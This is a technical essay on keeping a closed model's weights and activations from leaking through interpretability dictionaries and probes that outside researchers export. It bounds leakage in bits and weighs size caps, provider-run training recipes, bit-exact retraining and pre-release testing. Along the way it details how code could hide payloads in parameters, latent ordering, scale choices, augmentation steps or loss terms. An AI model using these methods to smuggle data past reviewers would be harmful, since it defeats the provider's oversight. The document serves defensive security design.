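Suppose 64 of the hosted dictionary's latents are active on each token, and an answer lists them with their scores. Identifying one latent among 131,072 takes 17 bits and its score takes another 16, so the answer for one token contains 64 × 33, or 2,112, bits. If the researcher's own code trained the dictionary, these answers could carry a payload, as a classifier's answers did in Song and colleagues' face-classifier experiment. The table compares the most that different outputs could carry, measured in uncompressed activations from the running example.

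| What leaves the boundary | Upper limit in bits | Equivalent in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a 50-page report (150,000 characters) | 1.2 million | 9 |
| Dictionary's answers for 10,000 tokens | 21 million | 160 |
| One uncompressed colour image, 1,000 by 1,000 pixels | 24 million | 180 |
| The dictionary file | 34 billion | 262,000 |

In practice, the first and third rows would be much lower, because a report that used every character for a payload would be gibberish and an image that used every pixel would look like static. The provider can also redraw each chart from the few numbers it represents, which removes anything hidden in the pixels. Query answers are harder to clean because the researcher may need the exact scores. The provider can round the scores, or report only whether one chosen latent was active, which takes a single bit. It can also limit queries. At 10,000 tokens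 a day, a thief would need about four and a half years to extract as many bits as the file contains.

These figures measure quantity, but even a very small secret can be valuable. A competitor could learn a lot from one sentence about how a provider designed its model or chose its training data, and no restriction on files will stop a researcher from remembering that sentence. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, in the same paper on embedded assessments, that on-site evaluators are likely to come across more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident. A provider that invites researchers in instead of exporting dictionaries will therefore lose less data in bulk, but may expose more of its trade secrets.

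The safeguards against people leaking what they remember are mostly legal and organisational. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, separating them physically from unrelated work, and limiting what they take off site. Brundage and colleagues would show the most sensitive material to only part of an auditing team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Assessors also have their own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, meant mainly to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems. These measures work better against carelessness than against a determined thief, but a thief relying on memory can't take a model's weights.

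Any provider that lets outsiders use a hosted dictionary has to decide how many bits of answers to release. Once it accepts a limit above zero, it could also consider releasing a very small file, such as a linear probe, which is smaller than the answers for 100 tokens.

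## The case for limiting the size of what leaves

A provider may never find out whether a file it releases carries a payload, but it can know the largest payload the file could hold. A file of B bits has at most 2ᴮ possible values, so it can reveal at most B bits, whatever the researcher's code did inside the boundary. The provider can rely on this limit without reading the code or knowing how a thief would hide anything.

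### A proof that covers any code

Suppose a thief wants to guess a secret, and without the file the best available guess would be right with probability V. Now the thief receives the file and makes the best guess for that particular file. Take any one of the possible files. The chance that the thief receives it and also guesses right can't exceed V, because the thief makes the same guess whenever that file arrives, and no single guess is right more often than V. There are at most 2ᴮ possible files, and adding up their chances gives

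chance of guessing the secret with the file ≤ 2ᴮ × V

Each bit in the file can at most double the thief's chance of success. Someone trying to guess a random 100-bit key starts with a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and a 40-bit file can improve that to 1 in 2⁶⁰ at best.

The proof also covers a researcher who conveys information by choosing among equally good dictionaries. The chosen file is still one of the 2ᴮ possible files, so the bits conveyed by that choice already count towards B.

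Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures leaks in bits, has a more general version of this bound. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, treat a program as a table with a row for every possible secret and a column for every possible output. Each entry is the probability that the secret in that row produces the output in that column. Adding up the largest entry in each column and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the most bits the program could leak to a thief who gets one guess, whatever the thief knew beforehand. No entry is larger than 1, so a program with 2ᴮ possible outputs leaks at most B bits. The same limit applies to thieves with other aims, such as guessing part of the secret or guessing it within several tries.

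Alvim and colleagues also proved that the limit covers secrets the program never handled, if they correlate with secrets it did handle. A dictionary file of B bits therefore reveals at most B bits about the model's design or training data, even if a thief can infer these from activations.

The bound limits new information, and a thief who already knows a lot may need very little of it. The image generator in Thellier and colleagues' attack supplied this kind of prior knowledge.

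A few bits can also be very valuable. Alvim and colleagues discuss a system that holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program that reveals the password of one user picked at random. The 10 bits this leaks raise a thief's chance of getting into any one account from about one in a thousand to certainty. They are useless to a thief who needs all 1,000 passwords, whose chance of success rises only from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰.

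### Limits the US government set on slow leaks

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense had to decide how much leakage to tolerate on computers that handled data at several levels of secrecy. Programs on such a machine could signal to one another through side effects, such as filling a shared table, and slowing these channels often slowed the machine for legitimate users too. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the department's criteria for trusted computers, therefore offered rough limits on channel speed. It treated more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate and it seemed wrong to call a machine secure if it could leak as fast as a terminal could display text. It accepted channels slower than 1 bit per second in most settings. It also said systems should, where possible, be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed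 1 bit in 10 seconds.

A later manual, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), said that no specific policy justified the suggested limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. It recommended assessing the threat in each setting and gave two examples. In the first, a computer processes 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits, and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. In an hour a thief could extract only 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would very probably detect such long use. The guide called this channel tolerable despite its speed. In the second, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for about eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second,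 one five-millionth of the rate it tolerated in the first example.

A dictionary is a very large release by these standards. The 34 billion bits of the running example would take almost 11 years to leak at 100 bits per second, and more than a thousand years at 1 bit per second. A linear probe on the same model has about 131,000 bits, which would take a day and a half to leak at 1 bit per second. A provider could release a new probe every two days and stay within the rate that the Department of Defense accepted in most settings.

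Activations are like the satellite images. There are many of them and each is worth little, so the guide's reasoning supports a fairly loose limit for them. A password in the computer's memory is more like the encryption keys. Any limit loose enough to let out a dictionary, or even a probe, would also let out a password, so the provider has to keep such secrets off the machines where outside code runs.

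The guide also proposed auditing as a deterrent, but it conceded that audit records can't generally show what a thief leaked, because the thief can encrypt it first. Anyone inspecting a dictionary has the same difficulty, since well-encrypted data looks like random digits, but a cap on the dictionary's size limits how much can leak even if every inspection fails.

### How many bits training stores in a parameter

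The format limit assumes that a thief could use every bit of every parameter. Ordinary training stores much less than that. If a provider could safely count only what training stores, it could allow a larger dictionary under the same cap.

Measuring this learned capacity is difficult with ordinary data, because a model can often reproduce something it never stored. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised the answer or learned to do the arithmetic. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random tokens. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Specifying one token therefore takes 11 bits, and specifying a whole sequence takes 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so the model has nothing general to learn and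 can only memorise.

A model that gives a sequence x the probability p(x) can help to compress it to about −log₂ p(x) bits. The saving is the amount the model has memorised:

bits memorised about x = 704 + log₂ p(x)

The saving is zero bits for a model that has learned nothing about x, which gives it a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, and 704 bits for a model that has fully memorized x, which gives it a probability of 1. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the training set and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets until the total stopped rising. They then divided that maximum by the number of parameters and got about 3.6 bits per parameter.

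Doubling the size of the file by storing each parameter more precisely added only 9% to the information the file held. Models trained with 16-bit numbers held an average of 3.51 bits of information per parameter, and models trained with 32-bit numbers held 3.83.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the same method to adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of a frozen language model. People often share adapters as separate files, as they do dictionaries. The most common kind, LoRA, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model, while retraining the whole model stored 3.95. Prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a few artificial input vectors, stored 0.19.

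In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in small models that learned random labels. The last column of the table shows each rate applied to 2.15 billion parameters, though nobody in these studies trained a dictionary.

| Source | What was trained | Bits per parameter | Total for 2.15 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whole models, 16-bit numbers | 3.51 | 7.5 billion bits |
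| Morris and colleagues | Whole models, 32-bit numbers | 3.83 | 8.2 billion bits |
| Tan and colleagues | Whole model, retrained | 3.95 | 8.5 billion bits |
| Tan and colleagues | Largest LoRA adapter | 3.40 | 7.3 billion bits |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapter on attention layers only | 2.03 | 4.4 billion bits |
| Tan and colleagues | Prompt tuning | 0.19 | 0.4 billion bits |
| Song and Ye | Small models, random labels | 0.785 | 1.7 billion bits |
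| Format limit | Anything stored in 16 bits | 16 | 34 billion bits |

The figures differ because they depend on how the parameters were trained and what they were attached to. Training time alone has a large effect. Tan and colleagues found that their figures were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, when the figures were still rising slowly.

Where parameters sit in the model also affects how much they store. Among adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, one on the layers that process each token separately stored 51% more per parameter than one on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Prompt tuning probably stores so little because its vectors can influence the output only by passing through the entire frozen model.

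Such a measurement can easily mislead. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to a frozen model with random weights, and it stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The figure was low because the scale of the frozen output layer prevented the model from giving any token more than about a 2% chance, not because an adapter needs a trained model underneath it to memorise much. Adding a single trainable number that multiplied the outputs raised the result to 3.23 bits per parameter.

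The low figure from Song and Ye probably has similar causes. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and each example's label carried just under 7 bits. They also trained with two methods that discourage memorisation: strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Song and Ye point out that their figures are the amounts these models stored, not the most that the design could store.

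The training objective also affects what a model stores. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes in the data for an ordinary question-answering task. Training on the correct answers stored 92% of the bits in the codes. Reinforcement learning, which only rewarded the model's own attempts, stored none of them, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly.

These rates have been useful for studying models that nobody has tampered with. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter as the basis for inferring the size of closed models from the obscure facts they know. Even for untampered models, the inferred size can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

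Measuring a dictionary's learned capacity would need a different method. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which convert directly into bits, but a dictionary returns an approximate vector. The number of bits it has stored about an activation would depend on how closely that vector must match the activation to count as a copy.

### Why outside code can exceed the learned capacity

All of these measurements are lower bounds on what the parameters can hold. Tan and colleagues estimate that a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters, a typical size for a 7-billion-parameter model, could hold at least 80 million bits. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, the adapter file has room for 640 million bits. A provider that based its cap on the first number would be treating a lower bound as an upper bound.

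The experiments with random data restricted storage in two ways that don't apply to a thief. The parameters had to be found by gradient descent, the usual training method, and the model had to retrieve the data by predicting tokens. Untrusted code can write any number directly into the file, and the thief can decode the file outside with any program. Song and colleagues harmlessly overwrote 22 bits per parameter in their newsgroup classifier, about six times the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

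In practice a payload has to stay below the format limit, because the dictionary must still work. If a dictionary needs 10 to 14 of the 16 bits in each parameter, as the early classifiers did, a payload could take up 4 to 13 billion bits without obvious damage. The estimate of 7.7 billion bits, based on 3.6 bits per parameter, falls within that range only by coincidence, because the two estimates measure different things. A cap based on spare precision would depend on how well the provider's tests detect damage, and the appeal of a cap was that it didn't depend on tests.

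Limiting the number of parameters without fixing their precision would be worse still, because each parameter could then hold any amount of information. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can memorise the labels of N well-separated inputs with only about √N parameters, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. On that basis, about a thousand parameters could memorise a million yes-or-no labels. This is consistent with the counting bound because each parameter needs about √N bits of precision, so a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each hold the million bits that the labels require.

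The safe figure is the format limit. Morris and colleagues give the same ceiling by showing that a model's memorisation can't exceed the information content of the trained model. A provider could justify a lower figure only by controlling how the numbers are produced, for example by running the training itself.

### What a cap should count

The bound holds only if B includes everything the researcher's code can influence. The simplest way to ensure this is for the provider to write the released file with its own program, which reads arrays of the expected shape, rounds every number to a fixed format and copies the results into a new file.

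This removes the metadata, such as names, comments and dates, and any extra entries like those that held the stolen CT scans. Requiring a fixed format prevents a researcher from submitting 32-bit numbers where 16-bit numbers would do. The provider should also reject the few 16-bit patterns that don't represent ordinary numbers, because a dictionary doesn't need them.

A researcher can convey information through the dictionary's size and release date as well as its numbers. Restricting the size to eight options limits what that choice can convey to 3 bits. The release date can convey between 8 and 9 bits if the researcher may pick any day of the year, and none if the provider sets it. These amounts are tiny compared with what the dictionary itself can hold, but a provider that claims a strict limit should include them.

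The order of the latents carries more. There are m! (m factorial) ways to order m latents, and a standard approximation gives the number of bits that the order can hold:

log₂(m!) ≈ m log₂ m − 1.44 m

For m = 131,072, the first term is 2.23 million and the second is 0.19 million, which leaves 2.04 million bits, or between 15 and 16 per latent. The provider could remove these bits by sorting the latents by the first number in each encoder vector.

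Sorting reduces what the example file can carry by only 0.006%, but it is still worth doing because it has no downside and closes a channel that no accuracy test could detect. The order alone could carry as much as 15 linear probes, which matters if the provider's cap is only a few million bits.

Many dictionaries have a similar freedom in their scale. If a dictionary keeps every positive score, doubling a latent's encoder vector and offset and halving its decoder vector doesn't change any reconstruction. The choice of scale could hide up to 16 bits per latent, or another 2 million bits in total. Rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 removes this freedom.

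### Adding up several releases

A limit on each file does little to limit the total leak if a researcher can request any number of files. Two files of B₁ and B₂ bits have at most 2^(B₁ + B₂) combinations, so together they can reveal at most B₁ + B₂ bits. The National Computer Security Center warned that users could combine covert channels, one after another or in parallel, and recommended allowing for this when estimating their speed, although the official criteria didn't require it.

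The total grows quickly for dictionaries. One example dictionary for each of 60 layers comes to about 2 trillion bits. A provider therefore needs a running total for each researcher that covers every dictionary and probe, plus the answers to queries if the provider also hosts a dictionary. A corrected version of an earlier file should count in full, because the differences between two versions can carry a payload just as well as a new file.

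Limiting the total size for each researcher isn't enough if colleagues can each claim a separate allowance, so the limit should at least cover a whole research group. A group limit still fails if two groups cooperate secretly, or if they publish their dictionaries and someone else combines them. The strictest option is a single limit on the total that leaves from one model. The provider would then have to ration access, since one large dictionary could use up the allowance of several smaller projects. Group limits are more practical, provided that the provider trusts the groups not to collude.

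The total should probably never reset to zero while the model remains valuable. The National Computer Security Center tied its limit for encryption keys to how long each key stayed in use, and a model's weights may be worth stealing for years. A new model could have its own allowance, because its weights and activations are different secrets. But anything several models share, such as a training method, would still be exposed to the sum of their allowances.

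### What smaller and coarser dictionaries lose

A size cap low enough to stop a thief may also rule out the dictionaries that researchers want. The dictionary in the running example is already small compared with the largest ones from Google and OpenAI. The table shows how much the format limit falls if the provider allows fewer latents or fewer bits per number. It assumes activations of 8,192 numbers and leaves out the small number of offsets and thresholds.

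| What leaves the boundary | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Format limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 131,072 latents | 2.15 billion | 16 | 34 billion bits |
| Dictionary with 131,072 latents | 2.15 billion | 4 | 8.6 billion bits |
| Dictionary with 16,384 latents | 268 million | 16 | 4.3 billion bits |
| Dictionary with 16,384 latents | 268 million | 4 | 1.1 billion bits |
| 100 selected latents | 1.6 million | 16 | 26 million bits |
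| Linear probe | 8,193 | 16 | 131,000 bits |

Cutting the number of latents makes a dictionary's reconstructions worse if it activates the same number of latents per token. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improved steadily as they made their dictionaries larger. A smaller dictionary is likely to lose the latents for rare or very specific concepts, because representing common patterns reduces the training loss more. This is a drawback for safety research, which often looks for rare behaviour. A dictionary with 16,384 latents is still reasonable to study, and Google has released some of about that size.

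Cutting the precision seems to cost much less. Suppose the provider rounds each number in the decoder to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values that span four standard deviations on either side of zero. If the rounding errors are unrelated to one another and the active decoder vectors point in largely unrelated directions, then

added squared error ≈ (5.3 / 4ᵇ) ‖x̂ − c‖²

where x̂ − c is again the reconstruction without its constant part. With 8 bits the added error is less than 0.01% of the reconstruction's squared length. It reaches about 2% with 4 bits, 8% with 3 bits and 33% with 2 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 should therefore be almost free, and 4 bits may be acceptable for many purposes.

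This rough estimate covers only the decoder. Rounding the encoder can change which latents the sparsity rule keeps, especially those scoring near the threshold, so a provider should test a format on an honestly trained dictionary before adopting it. Experience with language models is encouraging, since Morris and colleagues note that developers have compressed them to fewer than 2 bits per parameter while keeping much of their usefulness.

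Coarser numbers also make a payload harder to hide. If each number has 16 bits and its possible values are evenly spaced, a payload could take eight of the bits and still add less than 0.01% to the error. If each number has only four bits, a payload that takes one leaves three for the dictionary, and the added error rises from 2% to 8%. A provider that has trained a payload-free dictionary for comparison would have a fair chance of noticing the increase. Rounding therefore lowers the format limit and brings it closer to the amount a working dictionary could conceal.

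A researcher may not need the whole dictionary. A paper on deception might discuss a few dozen latents, and even 100 latents at full precision come to 26 million bits, less than a thousandth of the example file. The provider could release the latents the paper discusses and host the rest. Other scientists would then have a permanent copy of the directions the paper's claims depend on, but they couldn't use it to reconstruct activations or look for concepts the paper missed.

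If researchers want a complete dictionary, the cap has to be high. Even the version with 16,384 latents and 4 bits per number could carry about a billion bits, enough for thousands of activations, though only a tiny part of a large model's weights. A provider that worries mainly about its weights could accept that and keep a strict running total of what leaves. A provider that also trains dictionaries on its customers' conversations probably couldn't accept it, because a billion bits could hold a lot of private text. It would have to limit outsiders to probes and a few selected latents, or take control of the training away from them.

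## The case for a training recipe fixed and run by the provider

A provider can control the training by writing the program and running it itself. The researcher chooses the texts, settings and random seed, and submits them before any of the researcher's code has read an activation. After that, only the provider's program handles the activations.

To put a particular activation into the file, a program has to read it and then do something differently because of what it read. Choices the researcher made beforehand can't depend on what the program reads, and the provider's program has no instructions to hide anything. The file therefore holds only what ordinary training retains, though that could include whole activations if the data are so narrow that training copies them. This protection doesn't depend on the size of the file, so the dictionary can be large.

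The arrangement works only if the training program is both fixed in advance and written by the provider. A program written by the researcher can still react to the activations it reads when it runs, even if it was fixed long before. Using the provider's program doesn't help either if the researcher's code picks the training data after reading the activations.

The dictionary's starting values need the same care. In one version of their attack on hospital data, Li and colleagues assume that the thief can import a pretrained encoder, and note that the thief could present it as a standard foundation model that improves results. Starting values from outside can't already contain the secret, but someone could design them so that ordinary training stores individual activations in the dictionary. The provider can avoid this by generating the starting values itself from the seed.

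### How much each choice can reveal

Suppose the provider trains K dictionaries and lets the researcher's software, which has read the activations, choose one for release. This choice can convey at most log₂ K bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 training runs. Each further bit doubles the number of runs needed, so 40 bits would take about a trillion. At 10 bits per release, sending one uncompressed activation from the running example would take a thief about 13,000 releases and 13 million training runs. The channel is useful only for very small secrets, such as whether the training data included a certain document.

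If a researcher outside the boundary compares the error figures of 1,000 runs and asks for the best run, that choice leaks nothing beyond the figures themselves. Each four-digit figure carries about 13 bits, so the provider should add 13,000 bits to the researcher's running total for the full list.

Committing to a recipe in advance still allows trial and error. A researcher can study a released dictionary, change the settings and commit to a second recipe, because the second recipe depends only on information the provider has already released.

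The table shows the most that other choices could reveal if the researcher's code made them after reading activations.

| Choice | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| One of 100 saved stages of a single run | 7 |
| One of 1,000 finished runs | 10 |
| A 64-bit random seed | 64 |
| Which of a million documents to include | 1 million |
| The order of a million documents | 18 million |

A thief can reach the last three limits only by learning which recipe the researcher chose, for example because the researcher publishes it with the results. Scientists normally publish their recipes, and should. Publication is harmless if the researcher fixed the recipe before getting access.

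The choice of data is the most dangerous one to leave open. Song and colleagues' gender classifier leaked faces through artificial training examples, even though the training algorithm was standard. The code that added those examples resembled data augmentation, a routine step that enlarges a training set with altered copies, such as flipped photographs. Many machine-learning libraries have this step built in, so a reviewer who checked only the training algorithm would find nothing wrong.

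A probe can leak data in a similar way because it also learns from labels. With its 8,193 parameters, the example probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on 8,193 examples, barring unlucky coincidences among their activations, so the labels could encode 8,193 bits. Reading them back takes the activations of the same examples, so a thief who had only the probe couldn't easily do it, but one who could also query the probe on the provider's computers might.

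A dictionary learns, without labels, to reproduce whatever vectors it receives, so code that has read some activations and can then repeat, drop or alter others can steer what the dictionary learns. The provider's program should therefore run the model on a list of texts that the researcher submitted beforehand and take the activations directly from it. Any filtering should follow a rule written into the recipe.

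In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on a sequence of text determined entirely by one seed and a list of source files. Random generators started from that seed choose which source supplies the next document, and shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Unlike with ordinary data-loading programs, the order of the text stays the same when the number of machines changes. A researcher who submitted the seed and the list in a recipe would have no decisions left to make about the data.

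### Menus and restricted request languages

The simplest way to enforce a recipe is for the provider to offer a form where the researcher chooses from a few sparsity rules and loss functions, and sets the size and learning rate within fixed ranges. The provider should limit the ranges as well as the designs, because extreme settings can turn ordinary training into copying.

A menu permits only known safe options, which avoids having to recognise bad ones. Pickle files, a common format for saved machine-learning models, can run hidden code when opened. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that takes the same approach as a menu, letting a pickle file load only software components from an approved list. The security firm examined the published attacks and found that such a list stopped all of them.

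Researchers who need more freedom could write their experiments in a restricted language. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-developed example. NNsight is a programming library for experiments on a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs those experiments on large open models. As described there, NNsight turns an experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to the server, which accepts only operations on an approved list and gives no direct access to the model's parameters. Anthropic's internal system Garçon instead let researchers run arbitrary code, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model for safety.

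NDIF uses these restrictions to stop its users from interfering with one another. Its models are public, so it doesn't need to keep activations secret, and users can save and download them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the design for closed models, but it wouldn't stop a payload by itself, because the language can express a whole training loop and writing a payload takes only ordinary arithmetic.

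The language has also grown more permissive. Users can now write "ordinary Python" against any internal value, according to NNsight's project page, updated in November 2026. According to a guide to NNsight written for AI agents, submitted code runs directly as real PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, and the server returns any printed output to the user. The code can also branch, which means it can run different steps depending on the activation it has just read. A fixed recipe has to remove this ability. NDIF's documentation still lists a whitelist of Python modules, which may keep a user from taking over the server but doesn't prevent branching on activations.

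A provider of a closed model would need a much narrower language, one that forbids branching on activations and lets only the provider's own update rule change the dictionary's parameters. The researcher could then do little more than choose from preset options and write the loss function as a formula.

A looser language could still protect the weights, which are worth more than activations, but it would have to do more than block direct access to parameters. NNsight lets users apply single layers of a model to vectors they choose, and with a closed model they could work out some of those layers' weights from the results.

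### Training the dictionary a second time

Some researchers will still want to run their own code inside the boundary because they can fix mistakes faster that way. The provider can then ask for the recipe and train the dictionary again with its own program, since rerunning the researcher's code would reproduce any payload. If the two files match bit for bit, the researcher's code added nothing to the dictionary.

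A provider that completes the second run may not need the comparison, because it can release its own copy and delete the researcher's. However, the researcher may already have written a paper about particular latents, and a slightly different run might not produce the same ones. The comparison also matters if the provider can repeat only part of the training. An alternative that takes less compute, which Li and colleagues propose for hospitals, is for the data owner to fine-tune the finished model before releasing it.

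Exact matches are hard to get because computers round nearly every result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs combine the pieces in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same computation produces 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another.

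Donaghy and colleagues list several other causes. Some chips multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different kinds of hardware.

These differences can grow during training. A dictionary may be especially sensitive because its sparsity rule either keeps a latent or drops it entirely. If two latents have almost the same score and only one can be kept, a rounding error can change which one is kept and therefore which one training updates. Two runs could produce visibly different dictionaries even if nobody tampered with either.

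Many verification methods therefore allow small differences. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts discrepancies within a range set by experiment, on the grounds that exact replay is difficult in training systems optimised for speed. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) repeats randomly chosen training steps inside a sealed part of a processor and hides the choice of steps from the machine doing the training. It reports a deviation only if the results differ by more than a set tolerance, and it accounts separately for smaller deviations.

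That tolerance is acceptable for confirming that someone trained a model properly, but a check for hidden payloads has to require an exact match. If the check ignored just the last bit of each 16-bit parameter, the example dictionary could carry 2.15 billion bits past it, enough for about 16,000 uncompressed activations.

Donaghy and colleagues have shown that training can produce exactly the same result even on different kinds of hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order everywhere, fixes the rounding conventions and computes each random number from the seed and its position. This makes training somewhat slower, but it lets anyone repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

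Reproducing a dictionary's training is easier for a provider because it owns the machines. It can do both runs on the same type of GPU, in the same configuration, with the deterministic mode that most machine-learning software offers. It should also save the activations from the first run and reuse them. Otherwise, it would have to make the closed model itself reproducible. Storage is the main cost, but Goodfire's activations filled 33 terabytes, which is not much for a company that trains such models.

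Checking only some of the steps is cheaper but leaves a serious gap. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record compact fingerprints of the data and the model's state at every step, then replay a random selection of steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, about the size of the example dictionary, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. If a checker replays each step with probability p, the chance of missing all of k dishonest steps is

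(1 − p)ᵏ

If the provider replays each training step with probability p = 1%, a thief who cheats in 300 steps escapes detection about 5% of the time, but one who cheats in a single step, which is enough to write a payload, escapes 99% of the time. Always replaying the last step wouldn't fully solve this, because a payload written earlier into latents that never activate could survive the rest of training. The provider can reasonably replay every step, since training a dictionary takes far less compute than training the model it describes.

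Verification can also protect the researcher. When the provider runs the training, the researcher has to trust that it used the agreed data and didn't remove anything embarrassing. Liu and Sharma designed their records to let an outsider check what data went into a model without learning how the developer trained it. A researcher could use such a record to check that a dictionary's training followed the recipe, but someone on site would still have to confirm that the activations came from the right model.

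Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle confirm the training too, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The example dictionary is 215 times larger, so if the time per update grew in proportion, 100,000 updates would take about eight months.

### Research that a menu leaves out

A fixed menu of training recipes excludes researchers who want to invent better dictionaries, and dictionary designs have changed quickly. A menu drawn up in 2023 would probably have offered only the original sparsity penalty, without the TopK rule that OpenAI later used on GPT-4 or the learned thresholds in most of Google's Gemma dictionaries. Safety researchers also lose out if newer designs would have revealed something that the approved ones missed.

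Researchers can avoid much of this problem by developing a new design on an open model. Once the design works, the provider reviews the code and runs it on the closed model. Development doesn't involve the closed model's secrets, so researchers can experiment freely and publish everything. Much interpretability research already uses small open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. They regard this as a weakness of the field because the most capable models get too little study, but it also suggests that new methods rarely need a frontier model at the start.

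Code review is the weak point because a reviewer can miss code that hides data. In two of their methods, Song and colleagues hid data by adding a term to the loss function, and they warn that the data's owner could mistake it for an ordinary regulariser, a term that keeps parameters small or sparse. Someone may also have tampered with a library the code depends on. The provider's own program probably uses the same public libraries, so the provider needs to control which versions it installs.

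The provider would be safer discarding the researcher's code and writing its own version from the published equations. Its engineers would then have to review a page of mathematics instead of thousands of lines of code. They can check whether any term treats particular latents or parameters differently because of their position in the file. All three of Song and colleagues' methods for writing data into parameters did so, because a thief has to know where each bit is stored. This check would miss a loss function that openly rewards copying whole activations, but a competent reviewer should notice one.

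Rewriting code takes skilled staff away from other work. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack people with the time or experience to put safeguards in place for outside evaluators. A provider might agree to rewrite a few promising designs a year, and its choices would influence what the field can study. It would also be tempted to delay designs that might embarrass it.

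Some designs can't come from an open model. A researcher working on site might discover that the closed model's activations have an unusual structure and want a dictionary built around it. The researcher would write that recipe after seeing the activations, so it could carry a secret, but a short recipe can't carry much. If the researcher describes the loss function and settings in 500 characters of 8 bits each, and the provider fixes the data and seed and writes the program, the researcher's choices can convey at most 4,000 bits, about 3% of one uncompressed activation. The provider could reasonably accept that if it understands what the 500 characters would make its program do.

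## The case for checking and altering parameters before release

Few providers will want to rewrite every researcher's training program. A provider could instead let researchers train with their own code, and check and alter only the finished file before releasing it.

Before releasing a dictionary, the provider can check the file and withhold it if something looks wrong, or it can slightly alter every file, even those that look clean. Checking leaves a dictionary with no hidden payload intact, but it finds only what the provider thought to look for. Altering damages a payload without the provider having to detect it, but it also damages the dictionary.

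### How research facilities test models before export

Trusted research environments already face this problem with medical models. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, explain that hidden data was hardly a concern there until researchers began to train models, because hiding patients' details in an ordinary table took effort and risked discovery for almost no reward. A trained model can hold whole scans, which are worth stealing. Ritchie and colleagues found "no clear ideas" about how a facility's manager should check a model for hidden data.

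SACRO-ML, the main software built for trusted research environments, addresses the related problem of models that retain too much of their training data. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software tests a model before and after training.

Before training, SACRO-ML compares the researcher's settings with limits that the facility has set and the researcher can't edit. Its documentation gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts records into small groups using a series of tests. The researcher had allowed groups of one record, but the recommended minimum was five. A group of one may describe a single patient, so the software reported "Do not allow release". It also detects when someone has changed the settings after training without retraining the model.

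After training, SACRO-ML attacks the model. Most of its attacks test membership, meaning whether an outsider could tell that a particular record was in the training data. The best known, LiRA, trains many similar models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the real model's answer resembles more. Another attack gives itself more information than a real thief would have, because the facility can't know what methods thieves will use after the release. A third removes one value from a record, such as a patient's age, and tries to recover it from the model's confidence in each possible value. The result counts as a leak only if the attack works better on training records than on other people's, since any useful model lets an outsider guess some values.

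The reviewer receives a PDF and a machine-readable file with the results. *SACRO* (2023), a summary of the wider project's software, describes a tool that runs the attacks when a researcher asks to export a model, then gives staff a report and a recommendation. Some facilities tell researchers to expect this. For example, HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* says that staff will use tools to "interrogate" and "attack" any model a researcher wants to take out.

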